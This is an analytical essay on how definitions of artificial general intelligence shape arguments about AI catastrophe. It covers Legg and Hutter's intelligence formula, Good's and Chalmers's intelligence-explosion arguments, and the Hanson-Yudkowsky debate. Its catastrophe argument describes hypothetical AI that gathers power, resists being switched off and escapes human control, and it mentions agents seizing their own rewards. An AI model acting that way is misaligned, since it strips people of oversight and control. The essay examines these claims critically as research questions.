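# How definitions of general intelligence have shaped disagreements about AI risk

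## General intelligence, narrow AI and what makes a claim testable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, such as reading, planning, calculating, writing software and working out what a customer meant. Its usual opposite is narrow AI, which performs well only on one task or a small set of tasks, as a chess program does. The term AGI dates from 1997 and spread among researchers in the 2000s, and several large AI companies now name AGI as their goal. The best-known argument that AI could end in catastrophe for humanity also starts with AGI. People who disagree about that argument often disagree about what AGI means, including how many tasks count as "most", which people the system has to match, and whether a system that cannot learn on the job qualifies. Depending on how these questions are answered, a claim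 about AI can become easier to test or impossible to test.

### Breadth and level

The words "narrow" and "general" describe the range of things a system can do, not how well it does them. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, calls these two dimensions generality and performance and lays them out as the columns and rows of a grid. Both are needed to describe a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at long division but can do almost nothing else. Morris and colleagues classify calculator software as "No AI", however, and their examples of superhuman narrow AI include the chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The chatbots of 2023 were far more general but less skilled. They could attempt nearly any task in text and, by the paper's ratings, did most of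 them about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better.

A system's level of performance is always relative to a comparison group. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English has to outperform people who are fluent in English. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes a comparison with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. A program that translates Finnish clumsily would look mediocre on the first comparison and excellent on the second, because hardly anyone in most such samples reads Finnish.

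Breadth is no easier to define. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the grid, with only two columns, treats generality as a yes-or-no property. Their own *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in five steps, the highest of which covers every human cognitive task. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, uses a different test in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). He argues that a narrow system typically needs a human to reprogram or reconfigure it when its context changes slightly, so a system could do hundreds of tasks and still be narrow.

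### What a definition can refer to

*Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. About twenty of the entries for AGI define it by performance at tasks, and three more define it by economic importance. Definitions of the same term can differ widely. One entry defines "transformative AI" as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster. Another defines it as AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, a definition that many chatbots already meet.

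Maas sorts the terms into four categories. Essence-based terms describe the form of a system, such as having a mind or being general-purpose. Development-based terms describe how engineers might build it, such as by scaling up existing methods or copying a brain in software. Sociotechnical-change-based terms describe its effect on society, and risk-based terms describe particular critical capabilities. The choice of term has practical consequences once it enters the law. Maas gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty, which banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit" and so left a loophole for a Soviet system that could put nuclear weapons in space without technically putting them in orbit.

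A slightly different division is more useful for the dispute about catastrophe. The essence-based category combines what goes on inside a system with what the system can do, though the two can vary independently. How engineers built the system matters less once it exists. That leaves four things a definition can refer to: an internal process, performance on tasks, effects on the economy or society, and specific dangerous abilities.

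Definitions based on internal processes are the hardest to check. The philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", a computer that really has a mind, is the extreme case, since scientists have no agreed test for a mind. Learning is a milder case, and there is a decent reason to require it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises François Chollet's argument that performance tests measure skill and not intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. But an examiner can test learning from the outside by setting the system an unfamiliar skill to acquire. Morris and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues all require learning while insisting that only what a system accomplishes should count, so they treat learning as a kind of performance.

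Defining general intelligence by performance has a great advantage, because examiners can measure performance before anyone releases the system. They still have to choose which tasks to test and which people to compare the system with. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, sets the standard at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which specifies the people but leaves much of the work of choosing the tasks.

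Definitions based on a system's effects include what most people care about, but the evidence that a system meets them comes late. Whether a system changes the economy also depends on prices, laws and managers' habits. Morris and colleagues therefore propose defining AGI by a system's potential to do the work, whether or not anyone deploys it.

Some definitions specify dangerous abilities instead of comparing a system with a whole human being. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes "APS" systems, which meet three conditions. They outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that brings significant power in today's world; they make and carry out plans based on a model of that world; and their model represents fairly accurately what gaining and keeping power over people would lead to. None of these conditions requires a wide range of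 abilities. Maas thinks such definitions may be the most promising for regulators, but that nobody can be sure of having listed all the abilities that matter.

### The argument from general intelligence to catastrophe

Versions of the argument differ in length. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, compress it to two premises, and Carlsmith has six. With the key terms placed where they enter, it runs roughly like this:

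1. Developers will build AGI. (*General intelligence* enters here, and *narrow AI* as the thing that would not be enough.)
2. AGI will do AI research, each gain will help to produce the next, and the result will be superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". (*Recursive self-improvement* is the name for the loop, *intelligence explosion* for the very rapid growth it is said to cause, and *takeoff* for the period of growth.)
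3. The system will pursue goals, and its goals will differ from what people want. (*Misalignment*.)
4. Power helps with almost any goal, so the system will gather resources and resist being switched off. (*Instrumental convergence*: the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims.)
5. The system will be capable enough to succeed, and humanity will permanently lose control of its future. (*Superintelligence* again, now in the sense of power over people.)

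In Bostrom's version, as *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) reconstructs it, greater intelligence itself helps with almost any goal, so the reasoning in step 4 also supports step 2.

Which step of the argument needs the most support depends on what "AGI" means. Morris and colleagues report that Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots were already AGIs, because they could handle a wide range of subjects and tasks. On that meaning, step 1 is true, but step 2 is a bold claim, since being able to chat about many subjects does not imply a talent for AI research. On a strict meaning, where AGI must do everything a person's mind can do, step 2 seems much more plausible, but step 1 needs much more evidence. The argument goes wrong when someone accepts step 1 on the loose meaning and step 2 on the strict one. Carlsmith avoids this by using APS systems instead of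 AGI. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses a two-premise argument that also avoids it, by referring only to "extremely powerful" systems, though using that phrase assumes much of what step 5 has to show.

Müller and Cannon argue that the standard argument shifts between two meanings of "intelligence". The claim that people would lose control of superintelligent AI needs *general* intelligence, the full range of human cognitive abilities at human level or above. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis and which supports step 3, needs only *instrumental* intelligence, skill at achieving whatever goal one has. The usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the whole world, including people, into them. If the machine's intelligence is general, it can also reason about ethics, and Müller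 and Cannon think it could then reflect on its goal and see what is wrong with it.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for the argument. The paperclip machine can think about ethics, but it judges other goals only by its present one, and by that standard giving up paperclips is nearly always a mistake. This repairs the logic, because "intelligence" now has the same meaning at every step. It leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that a clever enough machine would discover and act on, which Häggström grants is unsettled.

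More careful definitions would not answer every objection, because some are about what machines will be like. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that this is enough for step 4. Money would help most people with their goals, but very few rob banks, because they also care about other things. The argument needs machines that want power so much, and mind the consequences so little, that they would disempower everyone to get it.

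### Falsifiable claims and definitional moves

A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some observation that somebody could make. "This kettle boils in three minutes" is falsifiable because someone could check it with a watch, whereas "this kettle boils when it is ready" would hold however long the kettle took.

Many claims are untestable only for now, while others are untestable in principle. Nobody can yet check whether there is life in the ocean under the ice of Europa, one of Jupiter's moons, but it is clear what a probe would have to look for. No probe could test the claim that Europa holds life that leaves no trace on any instrument. Claims about future AI can be untestable in either way, often depending on their wording. "Developers will build AGI by 2040" can be settled by that date if it comes with a written test for AGI. Without a test, the claim may never be settled, since critics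 can say of each new system that it is not *real* AGI and supporters can say that it is. Maas warns of this pattern, in which real AGI is always just around the corner and hardly ever a system already in use. If the claim has a test but no date, evidence could confirm it but never refute it, because AGI could still be built later.

A definitional move is a choice of meaning that settles part of a dispute that evidence was supposed to settle. Suppose the seller of a diet promises that everyone who follows it loses weight. A customer keeps to it for two months and loses nothing. The seller answers that she cannot really have followed it, because following the diet *means* eating little enough to lose weight. No result could now show the promise to be false, so a buyer learns nothing from it. The seller may be sincere. Every claim needs definitions, but problems arise when a meaning changes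 while the words of the claim stay the same, or when the claim turns out to have depended on that meaning, rather than on evidence, from the start.

Häggström's paper contains a mild, explicit example of a definition that can make a claim untestable. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked why the paperclip machine could not come to see preserving ecosystems as a worthier goal, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until something worthier turned up. That answer is fair in a thought experiment, where the goal is stipulated. Applied to real machines, it would mean that no such switch could ever count as evidence against fixed goals, so separate evidence is needed to establish whether real machines have them.

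### One imagined system under four definitions

Imagine an AI system that can do most remote office work as well as an expert, though no better than the best people in each field. It can keep a project going for months with the help of its own notes. It cannot do physical work, and its skills do not change after release. People can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether step 1 of the argument has happened.

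Learning is one criterion for AGI. The 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, which Burnell and colleagues quote, requires a system to learn to solve problems it "didn't know about at the time of [its] creation". The office system cannot do this, so by this criterion it is not AGI, no matter how good its spreadsheets are.

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, defines AGI by performance. Its brief *AGI* reserves the term for AI that can do the vast majority of non-physical work as well as an expert, even when a complicated project takes months. A system that can do most remote office tasks but can't learn new skills would meet this definition or come close, depending on whether those tasks amount to the vast majority of non-physical work. Its lack of a body wouldn't matter. Morris and colleagues also define AGI by performance, but they would have to exclude the same system because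 their "general" column includes learning new skills.

No one can say on the day a system is released whether it is transformative AI, in the common sense of AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It might qualify in ten years if it proves cheap and firms everywhere adopt it. With the same code, it might still not qualify if it costs more than the staff it could replace, or if the law keeps it out of most offices.

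The system as described is not dangerous in the relevant way under Carlsmith's definition. It plans, and it may well model the effects of having power over people, but it does not outperform the best humans at anything. If it gained one superhuman skill that brings real power, such as breaking into computer networks, it could immediately become an APS system, even though its breadth would hardly have changed and it still could not learn or lift a box.

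## How "artificial general intelligence" was set apart from narrow AI, 1997–2007

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races that Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed use of self-copying machines to build things atom by atom. Gubrud worried that states with such machines could multiply their arsenals within days, giving each a reason to start early and strike first. Gubrud thought advanced AI could cause much the same trouble even without nanotechnology. Dependence on people had limited weapons production during the Cold War, because people get tired, make mistakes, go home and sometimes refuse to fight.

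Gubrud's definition covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind, from running a mine to planning a battle. They do not have to be conscious or have any ability that the job does not require. Usability is easy to test, at least in principle, by putting a system in charge of a mine and seeing whether the mine keeps running. The comparison with the brain is harder to test because there is no agreed measure of a brain's complexity, and it is not obvious why complexity should matter if the system can do the job.

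The paper mentions that human-level systems might help to improve themselves, causing "an explosion of intelligence", and that machines might then escape human control. But its main subject is machines that carry out their governments' orders "without delay or resistance". That danger requires step 1 of the argument from general intelligence to catastrophe, in which developers build AGI, but not step 3, in which the machines' goals differ from what people want.

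### A title for a book

The researchers who popularized the term came up with it independently of Gubrud. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about attempts to build AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011) that he asked friends for a less controversial title than the working one, "Real AI", and that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". But Peter Voss, who founded a company to build AGI, said in an interview with Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the title together. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The book came out in 2007, and a series of AGI conferences began in 2008.

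The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil already used for much the same thing. Goertzel and Pennachin objected partly because its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed an insulting name for a program like Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that had beaten the world champion. They also objected because philosophers already used "strong AI" in Searle's sense, to mean a computer that really has a mind. Searle argued in 1980 that running the right program is not enough to give a computer a mind. In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers are so good that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand the questions or his own answers.

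If Searle's argument is right, good answers do not prove understanding, but a machine without understanding might still run a mine well. With the new term, people who disagreed about machine minds could therefore discuss what machines would be able to do, which is also what matters for most of the argument about catastrophe.

Goertzel liked the connection between the word "general" and the *g* factor, psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But he admitted that no real system will ever be totally general, since each will be better at some problems than others.

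Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes AGI as an attempt to return to the original aim of AI after years of work on single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, saw the term as "a pejorative". According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, she objected that it arbitrarily split researchers into those doing meaningful work on machines that could do everything and everyone else, whose aims then looked trivial. Goertzel had seen this danger. In MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he said he dropped the term "Real AI" because narrow AI is real AI too, although "narrow" can also sound dismissive.

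Bryson adds that many "narrow" projects, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped advance machine intelligence. If so, progress on games was some evidence about when AGI would arrive, and a forecaster who thought of AGI as a separate line of research would have ignored it. A forecaster could accept the definition of AGI without making that mistake, because the definition describes what a finished system can do and leaves open which research will produce it.

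### Legg and Hutter's formula

None of this gave anyone a way to measure general intelligence. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who had a chapter in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, tried to supply one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They condensed definitions of human intelligence by psychologists and other experts into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

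Ordinary IQ tests would not be suitable for computers. An IQ score only compares a person with other people, and the tests are designed on the assumption that nobody relies solely on tricks for answering IQ questions. A computer could do exactly that, so it might get a respectable score and be almost useless at anything else.

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent sends back an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count can notice and change its guess. The reward takes the place of instructions, as treats do when a trainer teaches a dog.

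An agent's score is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- $\mu$ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
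- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, the *reference machine*, which is an idealised computer that can run any program.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
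- $\Upsilon$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. IQ tests count 10 as correct, so in practice they reward using Occam's razor.

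*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging an agent by its decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments. The objection is somewhat persuasive. The sum needs weights of some kind, but the formula gives a simple puzzle far more weight than a complicated hospital, even though the puzzle may matter much less to people.

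### Two agents in three environments

Suppose there are only three environments. In the first, the agent has two buttons and earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from the last one. In the second, it can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. The third is chess. Legg and Hutter discuss all three games, but the numbers below are invented, and real complexities would be much larger. Perfect play earns a total of 1 in each game.

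One agent is a chess program that plays perfectly but earns nothing at the other games. The other is a simple learner that keeps a table of what it did and what reward followed, and plans two moves ahead. This earns it 0.8 on both the buttons and the slide, but it always loses at chess.

| Environment | Complexity $K$ | Weight $2^{-K}$ | Chess program's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
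| Buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Slide | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The learner's score is 0.8 × 1/8 + 0.8 × 1/32 = 0.125, and the chess program's is 1/1,024, or about 0.001. Legg and Hutter also rank an even simpler learner above Deep Blue. This ordering matches what people had meant by "narrow" AI, which was a system that excelled at one task but could do nothing else.

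The formula also makes the difference between narrow and general AI a matter of degree. But it combines breadth and skill into one number, so the score alone does not distinguish an agent that is mediocre at many things from one that is excellent at fewer.

### Can anyone calculate the score?

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter admit this but distinguish a definition of intelligence from a test for it. They compare their definition with the definition of randomness. A random sequence has no pattern, and nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. But if "random" meant "passes these twenty tests", someone could build a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed all twenty.

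This defends the definition well, but claims about actual systems still need a test. Legg and Hutter suggest trying an agent on a large random sample of environments and replacing $K$ with a computable measure that also counts how long a program takes to run. José Hernández-Orallo's older C-test, which he had tried on people, already used such a measure to grade puzzles such as continuing the series a, d, g, j. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) is an attempt to adapt the C-test to the age of large language models. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness worked on a practical version of the full formula, since a computer can approximate the full formula's value but never calculate it exactly.

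*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) adopts Legg and Hutter's formula but calls it "practically uncomputable" and substitutes a finite list of weighted tasks. Someone then has to choose the tasks and weights, which Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid by basing their measure on computation in general rather than on the abilities that people happen to value.

### The choice of reference machine

A deeper problem is that complexity depends on the reference machine. On a computer with a built-in command for chess, a very short program can describe the game. Suppose the complexities on this computer are 9 for the buttons, 11 for the slide and 2 for chess. The chess program now scores 1/4 and the learner about 0.002, so their ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

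For some purposes, the choice of universal machine hardly matters. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so complexities measured on two machines never differ by more than a fixed number of bits. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), mathematicians in this field usually treat the choice as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold on every machine. In prediction, a badly chosen machine causes only a limited number of extra errors, although Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, notes that the limit can be arbitrarily large. The choice matters more when ranking agents, because a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

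Hutter's AIXI is an ideal agent that no computer could run. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to those that are simpler to describe on a chosen reference machine, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence score as long as the score uses the same reference machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that a poor choice of reference machine can make AIXI behave badly.

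With a different reference machine, AIXI can score almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. To prove this, one can construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever, then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight.

Leike and Hutter use a related construction to bring any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, as close as they like to the top score. An agent that departs from the favoured behaviour gets zero reward from then on. They also show that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, so if two agents perform differently anywhere, each scores higher than the other under some reference machine. They call the measure "entirely subjective", though Hutter was one of its inventors.

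Much of its defenders' reply was already in the 2007 paper, where Legg and Hutter conceded that rankings can change with the machine and suggested allowing only simple machines. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and they found that the order of their simple example agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. Leike and Hutter say that the machines in their main proofs should count as unnatural, and the reversal in the chess example also needed an odd computer.

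Nobody has managed to say which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to do so by examining how easily universal machines can simulate one another, but this gives no stable way of weighting them. Another idea is to accept only machines that are easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. This may not exclude the rigged machines either. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, the length of the program needed to simulate a rigged machine grows with the complexity of the behaviour it favours, so a machine that favours doing nothing could be easy to simulate. Comparisons on one agreed machine are still meaningful, but a claim that one system is more intelligent than another in this sense is incomplete unless the machine is specified.

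### Intelligence with any goal

The formula measures an agent's intelligence by its success at earning rewards, whatever they are for. The environment sets the goal by determining what earns a reward. The formula has no term for whether that goal is good, or for consciousness or understanding, and these omissions are its most important feature for arguments about risk. Legg and Hutter reply to Searle that understanding matters only if it affects performance, in which case the score already includes it.

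Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a very intelligent system can have a terrible goal without contradiction. Bostrom's later argument about superintelligence relies on a similar idea, and METR similarly describes the danger of AGI as an "expert-level ability to pursue arbitrary goals". The definition also removes the ambiguity that Müller and Cannon found in the argument for catastrophe, because it treats general intelligence as instrumental intelligence across many environments.

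But this follows partly from how intelligence is defined. Müller and Cannon thought a real machine could reconsider a bad goal, and whether it would depends on how the machine works, not on the definition. Under the formula, a system with bad goals can still score highly, but that doesn't mean real systems will have bad goals.

Legg and Hutter note that an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to a person taking drugs. Their framework prevents this by keeping the reward outside the agent's control, but a real machine might be able to control whatever produces its rewards.

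The formula gives less support to step 5, in which the system is capable enough to take power from people. Most of the weight is on simple environments, and success at many simple games need not carry over to politics or war. It is also unclear where "human level" falls on the scale. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether some learning programs might score higher than a person. Using the formula to say when AGI has arrived therefore requires an added comparison with people, which Legg made much later with his "minimal AGI".

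### Wang's alternative

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, had defined intelligence differently in 1995, as a system's ability to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter quote this definition and reject it. They argue that if every real system is short of resources, the definition does not need to mention the shortage. If some new kind of computing removed the shortage, the resulting machines would be unbelievably powerful, and it would be odd to call them unintelligent. They also argue that people do not usually judge intelligence relative to the resources used. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be considered more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller.

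The rat is a good argument against ranking systems by efficiency, but Wang's definition can instead be read as making intelligence the ability to cope when there is too little time or information to work out the best answer. AIXI never has to cope with a shortage of computing power, so on this reading it is not the most intelligent agent possible and may not be intelligent at all. The same is true of a huge table that lists the right response to every situation, which Legg and Hutter would call intelligent if it performed well.

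The two definitions suggest different dangers. If AIXI is the ideal, machines improve by pursuing a goal more perfectly, and the natural fear is that one will pursue the wrong goal almost perfectly. A system of Wang's kind works from guesses and keeps adapting, so there is more reason to worry about its mistakes and how experience will change it. The definitions also differ on what counts as a gain in intelligence, which matters for step 2. Faster hardware can raise a system's score on Legg and Hutter's formula by letting it earn more reward, but it doesn't count as a gain on Wang's definition because it doesn't by itself make the system better at adapting with what it has.

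Legg and Hutter's definition fits the argument for catastrophe better than Wang's, because the harm a system can do depends on what it can achieve, not on how efficiently it does so. But every real machine will have limited time and information, as Wang's definition assumes, so AIXI may be a poor guide to how such a machine will behave.

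## What counted as self-improvement, 1965–2017

The idea of machines that design better machines is older than the term AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

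An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, good at designing machines. A machine that beat everyone at mathematics, law and poetry but was bad at designing computers would not be ultraintelligent. But the definition does not imply an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale and designs a successor that scores 110, but each later generation adds only half as much as the one before. Each machine would then design a better one, as Good expected, yet the next scores would be 115 and 117.5, and no machine would ever reach 120. J. S. Hall made a similar point. Even if people one day build a machine as intelligent as a person, and that machine can build another, it doesn't follow that either could go on improving itself without limit.

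*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) required only that the machine be "good enough" to design a better one. An intelligence explosion could therefore start with a machine that was very bad at poetry. The 1965 definition requires the machine to surpass humans at everything, which guarantees that it can design better machines but makes it much harder to build.

Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. His definition and date made the forecast testable, and it turned out to be false.

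### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an argument with numbered premises. "AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
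2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Every line of the argument also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to try. The conclusion would be almost trivial if anything that prevented superintelligence counted as a defeater, so Chalmers defined the term more narrowly. But if AI+ arrived and then stalled for lack of computers, one person could still call the shortage a defeater while another could say that the AI+ had never been able to build AI++. Chalmers admitted that the line between these was blurry.

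The case for premise 2 depends on Chalmers's idea of an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, explains that two of the supporting premises follow more or less directly from this definition. The claim that the first AI will come from such a method needs evidence. Programming probably qualifies, since all known software seems improvable. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to extend that method.

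The explosion happens in premise 3. If people built an AI+ that was better than they were at designing machines, it could design a better machine than any they could, and so one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. To rule out gains that shrink, as in the example that never reached 120, Chalmers used a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in a system's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Checking this empirical claim requires a scale of intelligence, and Chalmers assumed for simplicity that there was one. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The paper does define them, but only by comparison with people and a mouse. Those definitions are enough to state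 the argument, but not to tell whether a machine's latest improvement was larger or smaller than the one before.

### A mind that rewrites itself

By 1998 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was using the term "seed AI" for a system designed to gain most of its intelligence by improving itself. A seed AI could start far below the human level and reach it through self-improvement, whereas in Good's account the explosion came after machines had surpassed people. Step 2 of the argument for catastrophe could therefore begin before step 1 was complete.

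In *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1998) distinguished a self-improving "seed AI" from earlier ways of improving intelligence. Evolution had improved human brains from the outside, and people who took control of their own genes would be improving themselves only indirectly. A seed AI would improve itself directly, which he described as "C" optimising "C". Yudkowsky argued that each gain in intelligence would either produce enough further gains to keep the process going or fail to, so progress would come in sudden jumps separated by bottlenecks. The economist Robin Hanson had asked for a better argument than that superintelligence was unlike anything before it. Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that he had designed the seed AI and this was how he thought it would work.

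Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes recursive self-improvement from ordinary self-modification and from tuning within a fixed design. A recursively self-improving program has to get better at improving itself. Yampolskiy also notes that showing that a new version is an improvement can be hard, both for the program and for anyone observing it.

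The idea of a seed AI came with assumptions about how engineers would build one. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, another Alignment Forum entry, suggests that self-improvement would be harder for neural networks, because nobody designed them for it. Yet companies now use neural networks to help write the code for new AI systems. Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on whether the definition requires a system to rewrite itself or only to help produce a better one.

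### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the argument in late 2008 in a long series of blog posts, which MIRI later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is a sound effect for an AI rapidly becoming far more capable.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep the improvements secret until it can enter most of the world's industries at once and dominate them. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had any chance. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, but these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. Hanson counted at most three in human history that were large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

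Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools partly in order to build better computer tools. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. Hanson thought that if a head start in self-improving technology could ever let a small group leave everyone else behind, Engelbart's team should have been a good candidate. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

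Yudkowsky did not consider Engelbart's project a real test. In the discussion of *Recursion, Magic* (2008), he argued that the gains that mattered were "reinvestable", meaning they went into better tools for making still better tools. A mouse makes office work easier, but he doubted that computer science would be very far behind without it. More fundamentally, Engelbart's tools left the researchers' brains as they were. *Hard Takeoff* (2008) defined recursive self-improvement as "an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms", which no team of people with better tools had done.

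Hanson and Yudkowsky drew opposite conclusions from economic growth. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives a version of Hanson's view, though Hanson had not confirmed that it was fair. In this version, intelligent people have for decades used the proceeds of their discoveries to make more discoveries, and the world economy has grown roughly exponentially. There is no obvious reason for silicon to change this, and one AI would contribute little compared with an economy of seven billion people. Yudkowsky took the same decades as evidence that AI would grow much faster. He argued that people had achieved this growth without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve how their neurons process information, and that an AI could do the equivalent of all three.

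If self-improvement means people and tools making one another more productive, there are centuries of evidence about it, most of it against a sudden takeover by one group. Yudkowsky instead defined it as a mind rewriting its own methods of thought, which had never happened. His definition identified something new, but it also meant that no economic history could count directly against his prediction. Hanson objected that almost anything can be described as either completely new or another example of something familiar, so the question is which description predicts best. That seems right, but in 2008 neither man could test the descriptions on a machine that rewrote itself.

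Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether the gains would stay local. Hanson had earlier predicted that an economy with human-level machines might double in size every one to twelve months. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together, as it had with farming and industry, because ideas leak, firms buy from one another and competitors share standards. Yudkowsky thought one system could pull away from everyone else, as humans had from chimpanzees, because its output would directly improve its own ability. People could check whether the leading project's advantage grows or shrinks without agreeing on what self-improvement is.

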